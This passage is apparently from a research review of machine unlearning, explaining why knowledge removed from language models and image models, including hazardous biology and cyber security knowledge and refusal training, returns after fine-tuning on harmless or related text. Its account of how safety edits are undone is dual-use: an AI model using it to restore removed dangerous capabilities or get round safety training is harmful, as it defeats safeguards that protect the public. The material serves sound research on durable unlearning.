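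The selective edit is safe only if no harmless skill depends on the second weight. If another harmless input, (0, 1), originally had an output of 1, the edit has changed that output to −1.33. Repairing both harmless outputs returns the weights to (1, 1), the only values that preserve both skills, and the hazardous output to 1.4. With more weights and more harmless inputs, the share of the hazardous output that returns after the smallest edit is the squared length of the part of the hazardous input that a combination of harmless inputs can reproduce. Many harmless inputs that each overlap only slightly with the hazardous input can therefore together restore its output completely.

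*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves that robustly erasing a concept from an image-generation model must degrade related concepts whose internal representations overlap with it. Similarly, *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) finds that forgetting harms what the model should keep when the retained and forgotten data overlap heavily, while low overlap leaves some directions in which the weights can change without this harm.

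The small network also shows that shrinking the weights does not always prevent recovery. If both weights fall to 0.5, the outputs are 0.5 and 0.7. Repairing the harmless output changes the weights to (1, 0.5) and raises the hazardous output to 1.1, closer to its original 1.4. Stone and Jupp's theorem still holds, because it averages over desired outputs of either sign. Related skills often need weight changes in the same direction, so repairing one can partly restore another even after decay.

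### The same mechanism in knowledge graphs

In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) found something close to the two-weight mechanism in a practical system, an embedding model for knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". An embedding model represents each entity by a list of numbers and uses these lists to score how plausible a fact is. All facts about Paris share one list, so an unlearning method that changes it to make one fact implausible also makes true facts about Paris less plausible. Further training on true facts then moves the numbers back, which also restores the removed fact.

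The facts in a graph help predict one another, so even a model retrained without the removed facts can still predict some of them. Fazel and colleagues therefore give the retrained model the same further training as the unlearned model, and count as recovery only what the unlearned model gains beyond the retrained one. On one graph, a model unlearned with an existing method at first ranked the removed facts nearly as low as the retrained model did. After further training, it regained about as much as the method had removed, even after subtracting the retrained model's gain.

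Their theory treats the scores as linear for small changes in the weights. An edit then splits into independent directions, and in the simplest version repair multiplies the part of the edit in each direction by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\lambda + \sigma}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly a change in that direction affects the facts in the repair data, and $\sigma$ is larger when the repair is shorter or less complete. In the two-weight example, $\lambda$ is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. A complete repair has $\sigma$ close to zero, so it erases the edit to the first weight and leaves the edit to the second unchanged.

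Fazel and colleagues use this prediction to choose edits that later training reverses less. Across two graphs and three kinds of embedding model, their method reduced the excess return by 46% to 82% compared with the strongest earlier method for knowledge graphs. This is good evidence for the mechanism in these models. However, it is easy to see which facts share which parameters in a knowledge-graph embedding, and there is no equally easy way to do so in a language model.

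### Distinct and overlapping features

Some unlearning methods for image classifiers continue training on the retained data in the hope that what the model learned from the rest fades. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024) examine why this works so badly in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*. They treat fine-tuning as the removal method, but part of their analysis covers fine-tuning after deletion, which has the same form as repair.

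They use linear regression with more weights than examples. Fine-tuning takes the original weights $w_o$ to the nearest weights that fit the retained data:

$$w_t = \arg\min_w \|w - w_o\| \quad \text{such that } w \text{ fits the retained data}$$

The original weights $w_o$ already fit the retained data, so they are the nearest solution. Fine-tuning on that data therefore leaves them unchanged, and the error on the forgotten data stays at zero, whether or not the retained and forgotten examples share features. Real classifiers do change a little. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned one on nine of ten image categories, and it still recognised about 92% of the images from the tenth, while a classifier retrained without that category recognised none. Training on harmless data therefore seems to be a poor way to overwrite knowledge that an edit has left behind.

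In the next analysis, the developer deletes some weights before fine-tuning. If a feature appears only in the forgotten data, it is zero on every retained example, so fine-tuning never changes its weight, and a deleted weight stays deleted. If the forgotten and retained data have no features in common, the result is as good as retraining without the forgotten data.

A developer can keep the weights for features that the forgotten and retained data share, or delete them along with the weights specific to the forgotten data. If the developer keeps them, performance on the retained data needs no repair. In simulations of this case, the error on the forgotten data matched that of a network retrained without it. If the developer deletes them, fine-tuning can rebuild the shared features only as far as its examples cover them, and the network stays worse on the retained data if any are missing.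 The rebuilt features also become available for the forgotten data. In this model, repair can therefore restore the shared part of the removed knowledge, but not the part that harmless data doesn't use.

The two-weight network has one feature of each kind, since both inputs use the first weight and only the hazardous input uses the second. Deleting the second weight gives (1, 0), the same network as one that never learned the hazardous association. That would fully satisfy a privacy request, but it might not be enough for a dangerous capability, because the hazardous output is still 0.8. To bring that output to zero, the second weight has to be −1.33, which cancels the first weight's contribution. An edit like this does more than undo the learning, so it begins to look like suppression.

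### Alignment dynamics

All of these theories are about numerical outputs or scores. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, published in May 2026, work with the probabilities that a language model gives to its responses. They sort possible responses into acceptable and unacceptable ones and derive how one step of fine-tuning changes $s$, the total probability of an acceptable response. In the simplest case, with responses of one token and no interaction between different tokens, the change is

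$$\Delta s \approx \eta\, s(1-s)\Big[(q^+ - q^-)\cdot p \;-\; s\,\|q^+\|^2 + (1-s)\,\|q^-\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $p$ is the distribution of responses in the training data. $q^+$ describes how the model divides its probability among acceptable responses, and $q^-$ does the same for unacceptable ones.

Huang and colleagues call the part that contains $p$ the driving force. It raises $s$ when the training data resembles the acceptable responses more than the unacceptable ones. The rest is the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current state. When $s$ is near 1, the rebound force is negative, so it pushes $s$ back down. It is stronger when the acceptable responses are less varied. $\|q^+\|^2$ is 1 if the model always gives the same refusal, but only 0.1 if it spreads its probability evenly over ten refusals.

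The rebound force is just the part of an ordinary training step that lowers the probability of the model's current responses. Despite the name, the formula has no term that pulls the model back to its earlier state. If the training data has the same distribution as the model's own responses, the two forces cancel exactly and $s$ doesn't change.

Huang and colleagues tested the role of narrowness by training models to refuse harmful requests, varying how diverse the refusals were. The models with narrower refusals lost their safe behaviour faster in later training, even when that training used ordinary instructions. This result fits the theory but doesn't test it directly, because nobody can measure the two forces in a model of this size.

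To apply the theory to unlearning, Huang and colleagues count a response as acceptable if it doesn't express the removed knowledge. Unlearning raises $s$ but may leave $q^-$ unchanged. The model then rarely gives answers that contain the knowledge, but the ones it does give are as accurate as before. Training data on a related topic might resemble those answers more than it resembles refusals. Training on that data would then lower $s$ and bring the knowledge back, even though the data contains none of it. Huang and colleagues offer this only as a candidate explanation.

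There is evidence that a model can remain changed after its behaviour returns to its starting point. In one experiment, a small model was trained on safe answers and then on unsafe ones until its safety score returned to its original value. A model without this training gave the tokens of the safe answers a typical probability of about 25%. For the model with the longest safety training, the figure was still about 35% after the reversal. Models with longer safety training also regained the safe behaviour faster when they were trained on similar data again. This doesn't show that unrelated data would have the same effect.

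The paper limits its account to methods that change output probabilities, such as gradient ascent and NPO, and excludes methods that act on activations, such as RMU. It also limits the account to knowledge that the model acquired through fine-tuning. The derivation assumes a relatively stable kernel, meaning that the way training on one text affects predictions on another stays roughly the same. This is plausible for a limited amount of fine-tuning but not for the original training, in which a model picks up most of its dangerous knowledge. The cases covered are therefore close to the one in which Deeb and Roger found the least recovery, where invented birthdays were unlearned through gradient ascent or training on wrong answers.

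### Which assumptions fail for large models

The most obvious gap between the theory and language models is that the theory assumes a linear network. In a linear network, the effect of a weight doesn't depend on the values of the others, so the overlap between two inputs is fixed. In a language model, each stage works on the results of the one before, and an edit can change how much two topics overlap, as RMU does deliberately. A linear approximation can be good for small changes in the weights, but some unlearning methods change the model so much that it collapses.

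Several theorems also depend on training ending at the nearest perfect solution. Real repair usually stops earlier. In the two-weight example, stopping halfway through the repair would bring back 32% of the hazardous output instead of 64%. The standard training algorithms also adjust the step size separately for each weight, so they don't take the shortest path. Ding and colleagues' clean deletion requires a known list of features that only the forgotten data uses, and language models have no such list.

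Recovering a given share of an output doesn't mean recovering the same share of a capability. A 10% recovery in the underlying scores might restore most of the correct answers on a multiple-choice test, while a 64% recovery might restore almost none of the ability to complete a task with many steps.

The linear theories also do not easily explain the RMU checkpoint that regained most of its lost biology score after training on school mathematics. By Stone and Jupp's reasoning, training on other material should restore less than relearning the damaged skills. In the two-weight network, the hazardous output returns only because the harmless one recovers. But that checkpoint's MMLU score fell, so a weakened block explains the biology recovery better than overlap does.

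## Experiments that retrain edited models on harmless data

Removed knowledge had come back after harmless training well before the school-mathematics study. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) named this effect "benign relearning". The name is slightly misleading because the later training text doesn't contain the answers that return, so the model recovers them rather than relearning them. Researchers broadly agree that this happens but disagree about the cause.

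### Benign relearning in language models

In one experiment, Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a small model unlearn some of the invented authors in the TOFU dataset. They then trained it on text that named only one book by each author and asked it for the others. Before unlearning, the model could name both "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan" as books by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After unlearning, it gave the second title as "Tensor Law", followed by disconnected phrases. After training on text that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine", it wrote fluently again and gave the second title correctly.

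Success rates exceeded 70% after light unlearning and fell with more unlearning. A model that had never seen TOFU produced none of the missing titles after the same training, so the retraining text can't have supplied them. These rates don't count near misses, such as "The Whispering Heart" for "The Whisper of Hearts".

Hu and colleagues also made a model forget Hermione Granger, a character in the Harry Potter novels, and then retrained it on passages that never mention her. When they asked who campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the retrained model answered "Hermione Granger". After much longer retraining, it answered "Dolores Umbridge", another character. Recovery can therefore rise and then fall during retraining, so the result depends on when the model is tested.

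For hazardous knowledge, Hu and colleagues unlearned the WMDP material and then trained the models on general background text that didn't answer the test questions. GPT-4 graded the models' written answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after the later training, close to its original level. Some of that rise is probably repaired fluency, because the unlearned model wrote broken sentences, which get a low grade whatever the model knows. With RMU, retraining easily restored multiple-choice performance, but it could not effectively restore the model's ability to complete sentences on the removed material. The LessWrong author's check of written answers also suggests that multiple-choice scores can recover further than usable knowledge.

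Two other 2024 papers reported similar effects. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland found that unlearned models regained almost all of their lost performance after training on general web text. Łucki and colleagues found that hazard scores returned in both unlearned and refusal-trained models after training on retain data.

### A test with first names

Hu and colleagues used a much simpler case to study when recovery happens. They trained a model on lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they trained it on lists that ended right after "Anthony". These lists never included "Mark", but the model became more likely to write it after "Anthony".

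The pair came back more often when the model had learned it more strongly. When the original lists repeated the pair seven times, it returned in every test. With five repetitions it returned in 97% of tests, with three in 23%, and with one it never returned. Hu and colleagues argue that unlearning makes each word of the forget set less likely without removing the association between the words, so once the model readily writes "Anthony" again, the old association leads it to write "Mark" as well.

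They also varied the later training text:

| Later training text | Tests in which the pair returned |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| None | 0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that related text restores more of the removed capability, but the Japanese text, which contained the crucial name, did no better than gibberish, and the women's names, which did not include it, did somewhat better. "Related" could mean that two texts share a subject, particular words or a writing style, and these can have quite different effects.

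### Related text and encyclopaedia text

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from language models with variants of RMU. RMU pushes a model's activations on hazardous text in a random direction, but most of these variants use a direction that represents a concept, such as truthfulness. They then trained the models on harmless text from the same fields or on Wikipedia articles. The related text fully restored the hazardous knowledge, and the Wikipedia text didn't. Harmless text from either field even restored the removed knowledge in the other.

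The result across fields rules out new learning, since web pages about software can't teach a model dangerous biology. Shared subject matter or style also doesn't explain it, since journal articles and code repositories have little of either in common. A likelier cause is that the same mechanism blocked both fields. Dang and colleagues removed them together by pushing the activations for both in the same direction, so training that weakened the push for one field could have weakened it for the other. If so, the result reflects the edit more than any overlap between biology and hacking.

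The Wikipedia text's failure to restore the capability is harder to interpret, because Wikipedia was also the retain set. During unlearning, a retain term had held the model's activations steady on that kind of text. The model presumably still handled it well, so further training on it had little to correct, as after the selective edit in the two-weight network. The text may have failed because it was unrelated to the hazard or because the edit had barely changed how the model handled it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. School mathematics is at least as remote from virology, yet training on it restored most of the biology score that an RMU checkpoint had lost.

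The edits that reduced hazard scores to about the level of guessing also lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by 2.5 to 6.7 points. The comparison of training texts measured hazardous knowledge, so it doesn't show whether the related text repaired this damage or only disturbed the block on that knowledge.

### The case for shared topic

BLUR, a 2025 benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues, ranks the text used to retrain a model after unlearning by how closely its topic matches the removed material. For Harry Potter, the closest text describes Potter himself, the next describes wizards and magic in general, and the most distant is "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless placeholder text. Retraining on closer text brought back more of the removed material, and the paper concludes that topic matters most.

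Yoon, Hong and colleagues dispute this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (February 2026). They point out that the three bodies of text differed in size, so the models trained on closely related text had also received more training. BLUR also measured recovery at a fixed point, although recovery rises and falls during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training and recorded its best result, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even the placeholder Latin restored about as much as the text about Potter.

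The criticism of the original comparison is convincing, but the new comparison also has a weakness. It scores an answer by how much of its wording matches the original model's answer, so a model that has recovered its ability to write normal sentences will score higher even if it gets the facts wrong. Taking the best of several measurements also tends to inflate the scores by chance. The similar scores could therefore mean that all three texts repaired the model's writing to a similar degree. That seems the most likely explanation for the "Lorem ipsum" result, since that text contains no information about Harry Potter.

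### The case for shared sentence form

Yoon and colleagues propose that the form of the sentences drives recovery. They measure how similar two strings are by

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other, and $|s|$ is the length of a string. "Cat" and "cart" differ by one insertion and the longer word has four letters, so their similarity is 0.75.

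Their main experiment again uses TOFU. The unlearned model has to forget the full names of certain invented authors, which the original model could give when told where and when each was born. One group of models then trains on other questions about the same authors, such as their genres or awards. Another trains on name questions about different authors. The average similarity to the removed questions and answers is 0.23 for the text about the same authors and 0.45 for the text about different authors.

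Training on the same form of question restored far more than training on the same authors did, under all three unlearning methods tested. In one set of results, it brought back up to 80% of the forgotten names, while training on the same authors brought back none. A model that had never learned about the forgotten authors produced none of the names after either kind of training, so the restored names must have come from the old weights.

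This is strong evidence that form matters in TOFU, but the comparison is slightly biased against finding an effect of topic. The questions about the same authors usually state the name and ask for a fact, while the test states facts and asks for the name. Language models that learn a fact in one direction often can't use it in the other, which may be why the same-author text failed. A fairer comparison would keep the same authors and question direction and change only the wording.

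Yoon and colleagues tried two further cases in which the model had picked up the knowledge in its original training. In one, a model had to forget answers to simple questions about Harry Potter. Retraining on passages about Potter restored little of this knowledge, even though the passages contained full or partial answers to half of the test questions. Questions and answers about other fictional worlds, phrased the same way, had a strong effect. But some scores ended up higher than before the unlearning, which recovery can't explain. The question-and-answer text probably also taught the model to answer this kind of question better, which prose passages wouldn't do.

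The other case addresses the objection that practice at answering questions explains the recovery. The removed material was an ordinary biochemistry passage about an enzyme involved in blood pressure. One training text kept the passage's structure but replaced its key terms with nonsense, and the other imitated the form of the test questions. Training on the nonsense passage restored almost everything, while training on the imitation questions restored much less, so practice at answering questions can't fully explain the recovery. However, the nonsense passage still used the enzyme's name, so it shared some of the original's topic as well as its form, and the experiment doesn't separate the two as cleanly as intended.

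### Why sentence form might matter

For a small training step of size $\eta$, the effect of the later text on the removed text is approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{removed}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{later}} \cdot g_{\text{removed}}$$

where $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the model's loss on the removed text and each $g$ is a gradient, the list of numbers that says how the loss on a text changes with each weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the later text makes the removed text more likely too. This is the equivalent of overlap in the two-weight network. Yoon and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients in the unlearned models and found that same-form text was much better aligned with the removed text than same-topic text was.

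They also looked at which words the unlearning had suppressed. An answer such as "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" consists of a template that recurs across many answers and a name that belongs to one. They compared the loss on the two parts:

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{name}}}$$

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so unlearning was mostly damaging the template. When the researchers supplied the template, the unlearned model still completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, so unlearning had not removed the names. Training on other authors' names repaired the template, and the model produced the forgotten names again. This is the same mechanism as in the "Anthony Mark" example, except that the repaired text is a whole phrase instead of "Anthony".

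This experiment is closer to ordinary repair than most because the same-form questions came from the retain set. A developer who noticed that the model could no longer name the remaining authors might well train it on such questions.

It's less clear how far the explanation extends beyond TOFU, where many questions follow the same pattern. Scientific papers are much more varied. Yoon and colleagues argue that small differences in form account for the differences in recovery between the texts in BLUR, but their similarity scores on the WMDP material are 0.22, 0.21 and 0.18 from the most to the least related text. These scores are so close that almost any explanation would fit them. Form doesn't account for the recovery across fields that Dang and colleagues found.

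Topic and form may both be rough proxies for how strongly training on a text counteracts a particular edit, which would depend on what the edit changed. If the edit mainly suppressed a template, training on text with the same template would undo it, whereas if it shifted two fields in the same direction, text from either field could undo it. Whether topic or form drives recovery would then depend on the edit, and results from one unlearning method might not hold for another.

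### Varying the form before unlearning

If unlearning fails because it suppresses a shared template, removing that template from the forget set should help. Yoon and colleagues rewrote the forget questions in many different ways before unlearning, which they call syntactic diversification. The loss ratio then settled near 1, meaning that unlearning suppressed names and templates about equally. After enough unlearning, neither training the model on the same-form questions nor supplying the template brought the names back.

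Collateral damage also fell. On a combined score from 0 to 1 for what the model should keep, knowledge of the remaining invented authors rose from 0.16 to 0.31 and knowledge of real authors from 0.40 to 0.49, while general world facts stayed at about 0.61. Changing the form of the forget set changed how much of the removed knowledge came back, which is also evidence about the cause of the recovery.

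However, the later training text was the same in both cases, and it resembled the rewritten questions much less than it resembled the original ones. The test shows that the remedy blocks the route Yoon and colleagues identified, but other text might still restore the names.

In the same paper, models that had learned to refuse or to say "I don't know" recovered almost completely after same-form training, much more than those unlearned by gradient ascent or NPO. In the school-mathematics study, the refusal-trained checkpoint regained little, perhaps because mathematics problems don't look much like the questions it had learned to refuse.

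### Image classifiers

Image classifiers are small enough that researchers can train a comparison model from scratch without the removed material. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They made classifiers forget particular training images, mainly unusual pictures of airplanes.

A classifier that has never seen the forgotten airplane images still recognises about half of them, because it has learned from other airplanes. Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on the forgotten images down to about the same level, as successful unlearning would. When Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the unlearned classifiers on the retain set alone, accuracy on the forgotten images rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. The classifier that had never seen them stayed at about 50% after the same training,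 so almost all of the gain was recovery. The researchers found the same pattern with unusual images from all ten categories, in a larger network and on other image collections.

Testing on typical airplanes would have made every unlearning method look equally good, because a classifier recognises nearly all of them whether or not they were in its training data. Tests of hazardous knowledge may have the same problem. If a model can answer a question by general reasoning, its answer is weak evidence of whether the unlearning worked.

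These results also limit how widely the explanation suggested above for the Wikipedia text applies. The methods that failed had already used the retain set during unlearning, yet training on the same data afterwards still undid the edit. Perhaps retain training can be safe while the forget loss opposes it, but not afterwards. Or the classifiers' retain images, which included other airplanes, may have been much closer to the removed images than Wikipedia is to virology.

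When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with new images of the same kind, recovery was somewhat weaker. This fits Stone and Jupp's result that learning new associations restores less than relearning old ones.

The methods that best resisted recovery had generally moved the weights farthest from the original model. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried damaging the model by adding random noise to every weight, then repairing it by training on the retain set. Much less of the forgotten material came back than with earlier methods. This doesn't contradict Stone and Jupp, who predict a small gain when a network has far more weights than examples, as this one does. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images, so part of the damage remained.

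### Image generators

Text-to-image models, most of which are diffusion models, have the same problem. Developers use concept erasure to try to make these models unable to draw certain things. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) calls the return of erased concepts after later fine-tuning "concept resurgence".

Erased concepts sometimes return even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. One image model was trained further after automobiles had been erased from it. When prompted for an airplane, a concept it was supposed to keep, it generated an automobile. Four of the seven erasure methods compared had this fault on at least one task, and the other three appeared robust. Resurgence also became more severe as more concepts were erased, and the increase was sharp for the one method examined in detail. This could matter for removing hazardous knowledge, which covers many subjects, but language models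 may not behave the same way.

People who download an image generator often customise it, for example to draw their own dog or imitate a style. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, November 2026) finds that customisation can weaken or reverse the erasure of a concept, even when it has nothing to do with that concept. Customising an ordinary model barely changes how some parts of the network behave. In an erased model, later training tends to move those same parts back toward their original behaviour. The paper's method erases the concept by changing other parts of the network, which made the erasure more resistant to several kinds of customisation.

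Users do this training to add something to the model and may never have noticed any damage, so it isn't repair. It resembles the hospital's fine-tuning of a model on discharge summaries. New learning is again an unlikely explanation for the return of a removed capability, because pictures of a dog can't teach a model what a gun looks like.

### How ordinary repair differs

A developer who repairs a model will normally stop training when the harmless skills are back. Most of these experiments instead train for a fixed period or, like Yoon and colleagues' comparisons, look for the point at which the most removed knowledge has returned. If the harmless skills return well before the dangerous knowledge, the developer could stop in between and keep most of the benefit of the edit. If they return together, as the template and the names seem to in TOFU, there is no good place to stop. Distinguishing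 these cases requires measuring both kinds of knowledge repeatedly during training, not just before and after.

Many of the edits were also cruder than a developer would release. The gradient-ascent models wrote broken sentences or lost most of what they knew about the remaining authors, so they needed a lot of repair. A more selective edit would need less training afterwards, and that training might disturb it less. But real repair would probably use a much broader mixture of text than these experiments did. A broad mixture is more likely to include something that undoes the edit, though its other parts might pull the weights in different directions. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

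The best-controlled results concern invented authors and individual photographs, where a model that never learned the material is easy to make. Deeb and Roger's results on birthdays suggest that facts taught by fine-tuning can behave differently from those learned in original training. The return of a forgotten name is also weak evidence that a skill with many steps, such as planning a computer attack, would return.

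## Experiments in which repair is part of the removal

Most unlearning methods already include some repair through the retain term. If repair restores what was removed, the retain term and the forget loss partly undo each other. Sondej and Yang (2025) argue in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that this often happens, and that developers should avoid damaging the model rather than repair it afterward.

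### Small damage and large reversals

In September 2025 they reported 50 unlearning runs on WMDP questions. In each run they noted when the model's loss on harmless text had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. Afterwards, as Deeb and Roger had done, they retrained the model on some of the removed facts and tested it on others. Accuracy on the tested facts rose, but no higher than it had been at the 0.1% mark. Suppose a run lowers accuracy from 60% to 50% by that mark and to 30% by the end. Retraining might bring accuracy back up to 50%, but not to 60%.

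If a model's loss is 2, it typically gives the correct next token a probability of 13.53%, and a 0.1% rise in loss lowers that to 13.51%. A change this small would almost certainly not show up on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, so a developer who sees no collateral damage on MMLU may have raised the loss by much more than 0.1%.

The evidence for the exact figure is weak. Sondej and Yang found it by trial and error, as the highest threshold at which the pattern held in their runs, so new runs will probably produce exceptions. They also use it to explain why Deeb and Roger saw so much recovery, saying that those experiments allowed 5% damage. But Deeb and Roger's 5% limit was on the drop in accuracy on harmless questions, while Sondej and Yang's threshold measures a rise in loss, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

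### Why unlearning Paris weakens Madrid

Training can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by weakening the link between France and Paris. It can also do so by disrupting how the model handles the word "capital" or by weakening its tendency to follow "is" with an answer, but the last two changes affect many other sentences.

Sondej and Yang compared the weight update that would unlearn the Paris sentence with the one that would unlearn "The capital of Spain is Madrid". The cosine similarity of the two updates was 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If the updates are about the same size, a small step that unlearns the Paris sentence should weaken the Madrid sentence 84% as much. Nobody tested this prediction by counting wrong answers about Spain. In the two-weight example, an overlap of 0.84 would mean that repairing the harmless output brings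 back about 71% of the removed one.

The similarity was 0.54 for the German sentence about Paris but only 0.04 for the Portuguese one, and about 0.08 for more distant English facts. Unlearning the English sentence therefore affects an English sentence about Spain much more than it affects the same fact about France in Portuguese. The update seems to act largely on a kind of English sentence, which fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that unlearning mostly suppressed a shared template.

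On this account, retraining brings back removed knowledge because it repairs the shared part. Training on text about other capitals repairs whatever the model needs to complete such sentences, so the model recovers Paris as well as Madrid. Sondej and Yang retrained on hazardous facts, but the same reasoning applies to harmless text that relies on the same representations (patterns of activations that stand for something).

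Harmless text may have done this in one of their runs. The run tested Circuit Breakers, an earlier method that pushes activations on hazardous text away from their original values and uses a retain term to keep activations on harmless text steady. Accuracy on the cyber security questions fell, then abruptly rose again while the unlearning was still going on. The retain text was ordinary web text about computing. Some of it may have mentioned facts from the test, but the model would more likely have learned those gradually. Sondej and Yang attribute the rise to the retain term, which is plausible. But they also found the method very sensitive to its settings, so unstable training may have contributed.

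### Removing what the facts have in common

Their remedy is to take the shared part out of the update before applying it. In the parts of the network that they edit, the update from a single token has the form

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\,a^{\top}$$

where $W$ is a table of weights, $a$ is the list of activations entering it, $g$ is the gradient at its output and $\eta$ is the step size. The similarity between the updates for two facts is then the similarity of their activations multiplied by the similarity of their gradients. Making either of these small is enough to stop one update from disturbing the other fact.

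Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, or CIR, does this for both. It collects the activations from many passages and finds their average and their principal components, which are the directions in which they vary most. It then subtracts whatever part of the activations lies along those directions:

$$a_{\text{pure}} = a - \sum_i (a \cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

Each $p_i$ is a unit vector along one of the common directions. The method treats the gradients the same way and computes the update from what is left.

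Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 0) for Paris and (3, 0, 1) for Madrid. Their cosine similarity is 0.9 because they share a large first number. Once the method removes that shared direction, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) remain, and an update based on one has no effect on the other. Real activations don't separate so neatly, but the principle is the same as in the selective edit to the second weight of the two-weight network.

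CIR treats common representations as irrelevant to the particular fact being removed, so nobody has to specify which representations are general. This works for isolated facts. Sondej and Yang say the method would need changing to remove tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the representations behind those may be common in ordinary text. A skill such as programming probably raises the same difficulty, since CIR will not remove the parts of a dangerous skill that rely on representations common in ordinary text.

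### How much better the selective method did

Sondej and Yang compared CIR with Circuit Breakers and with GradDiff, which adds a retain term to gradient ascent. They stopped CIR once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Neither of the other methods lowered hazard accuracy by more than one percentage point under that limit, so Sondej and Yang raised the limit for those two to 3%. By their calculation, the drop in accuracy measured after retraining was 80 times as large for CIR as for the better of the other two methods in biology, and 30 times as large in cyber security.

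The larger allowance helped the older methods in one sense, since they could hardly unlearn anything without it. But if Sondej and Yang are right about damage, the extra unlearning it allowed was the kind that retraining reverses. The older methods do badly under either limit, so CIR's advantage doesn't depend on the choice. However, the comparison can't show how durable the older methods' unlearning would have been if they had achieved it without damage.

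The multiples mean little because the tests were so small. A drop of 40 points is 80 times a drop of half a point, but only 20 times a drop of two points. The biology test after retraining covered only the facts held back from retraining, about 22 questions. Half a point is about a tenth of one question, which can't be reliably distinguished from two points on a test that small. The cyber security test was also small, with about 30 questions. It is safer to say that the older methods' unlearning almost entirely disappeared, while much of CIR's remained.

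The forget text also consisted of short sentences written from the test questions. The experiment therefore shows that CIR can remove a short list of known facts, an easier task than removing a field of knowledge. Sondej and Yang estimate that real protection would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and say good forget text for that doesn't exist yet.

A later paper, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), tested CIR on hazardous biology, cyber security and the years of historical events. Adding CIR to the unlearning losses preserved other abilities better and made the unlearning harder to reverse. Some of the removed capability could still be recovered, but less of it when the researchers added a second technique aimed at minor components of the representations. These results support the idea behind CIR, but not the near-ideal robustness that Sondej and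 Yang report for biology.

### Does the damage cause the reversal?

Damage to the model may make unlearning reversible, because repairing the damage also restores the knowledge. Or the damage may only be a sign of a poorly aimed edit, one that disturbs general representations and leaves the fact in the weights. In the first case, preventing the damage by any means should help. In the second, a stronger retain term might keep the loss on harmless data steady without removing the knowledge.

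The best evidence for a causal role comes from a run in which Sondej and Yang kept the same method, CIR, but let it continue to 1% damage. The extra unlearning hardly lowered accuracy after retraining. Accuracy was already close to guessing, so there may have been little left to remove. Sondej and Yang reply that the model's probability of writing the harmful answer was still falling, so unlearning was continuing but wasn't lasting. But by then CIR may have had no way left to target the fact without affecting anything else, in which case its edits became less precise as the damage grew.

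*Distance Is Not Enough* (August 2026) favours the second reading. Siddiqui and colleagues had found that image classifiers resisted recovery better when unlearning moved their weights farther from the original model. The new paper points out that a random disturbance, or one that ruins harmless skills, can move the weights just as far as a selective edit. It proposes a measure of whether an edit concentrates on the weights that matter for the forget set and spares those that matter for the retain set. Across several methods, benchmarks and language model families, this measure tracked resistance to relearning more reliably than distance did. Like Sondej and Yang, the paper counts damage to retained skills against an edit, but a correlation across models can't establish causation.

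Knowledge can also return without any visible repair. The RMU checkpoint trained on school mathematics regained its biology score while its MMLU score fell, so repairing general damage can't be the only way to recover removed knowledge.

### Repairing the closest skills last

In *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (March 2026), Cheng, Li and colleagues tested an approach very close to deliberately ruining the related skills and then restoring them. This approach should work badly if damage always makes unlearning reversible. Entanglement means that harmless and unwanted skills depend on the same facts, representations or weights. They studied it in classifiers, where it is easy to identify the retained examples closest to the forgotten ones.

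In one experiment, a classifier that sorted photographs into 20 broad categories had to forget one kind of fish, the aquarium fish. The first stage raised the loss on aquarium fish and held it steady on everything that wasn't a fish, but did nothing to protect other kinds of fish. Afterwards, on its training images, the classifier recognised none of the aquarium fish as fish and only 0.1% of the other fish. The second stage repaired recognition of the other fish, which rose to 98%, while recognition of aquarium fish stayed at zero.

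When Cheng and colleagues protected the other fish from the start, the first stage left 7% of the aquarium fish recognisable. Accuracy on new images of other fish was also lower than with the full method, at 73% compared with 78%. They attribute this to conflicting gradients, since one term is meant to make a fish less recognisable while another is meant to preserve nearly the same thing. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with RMU when the retain text was close to the forget text.

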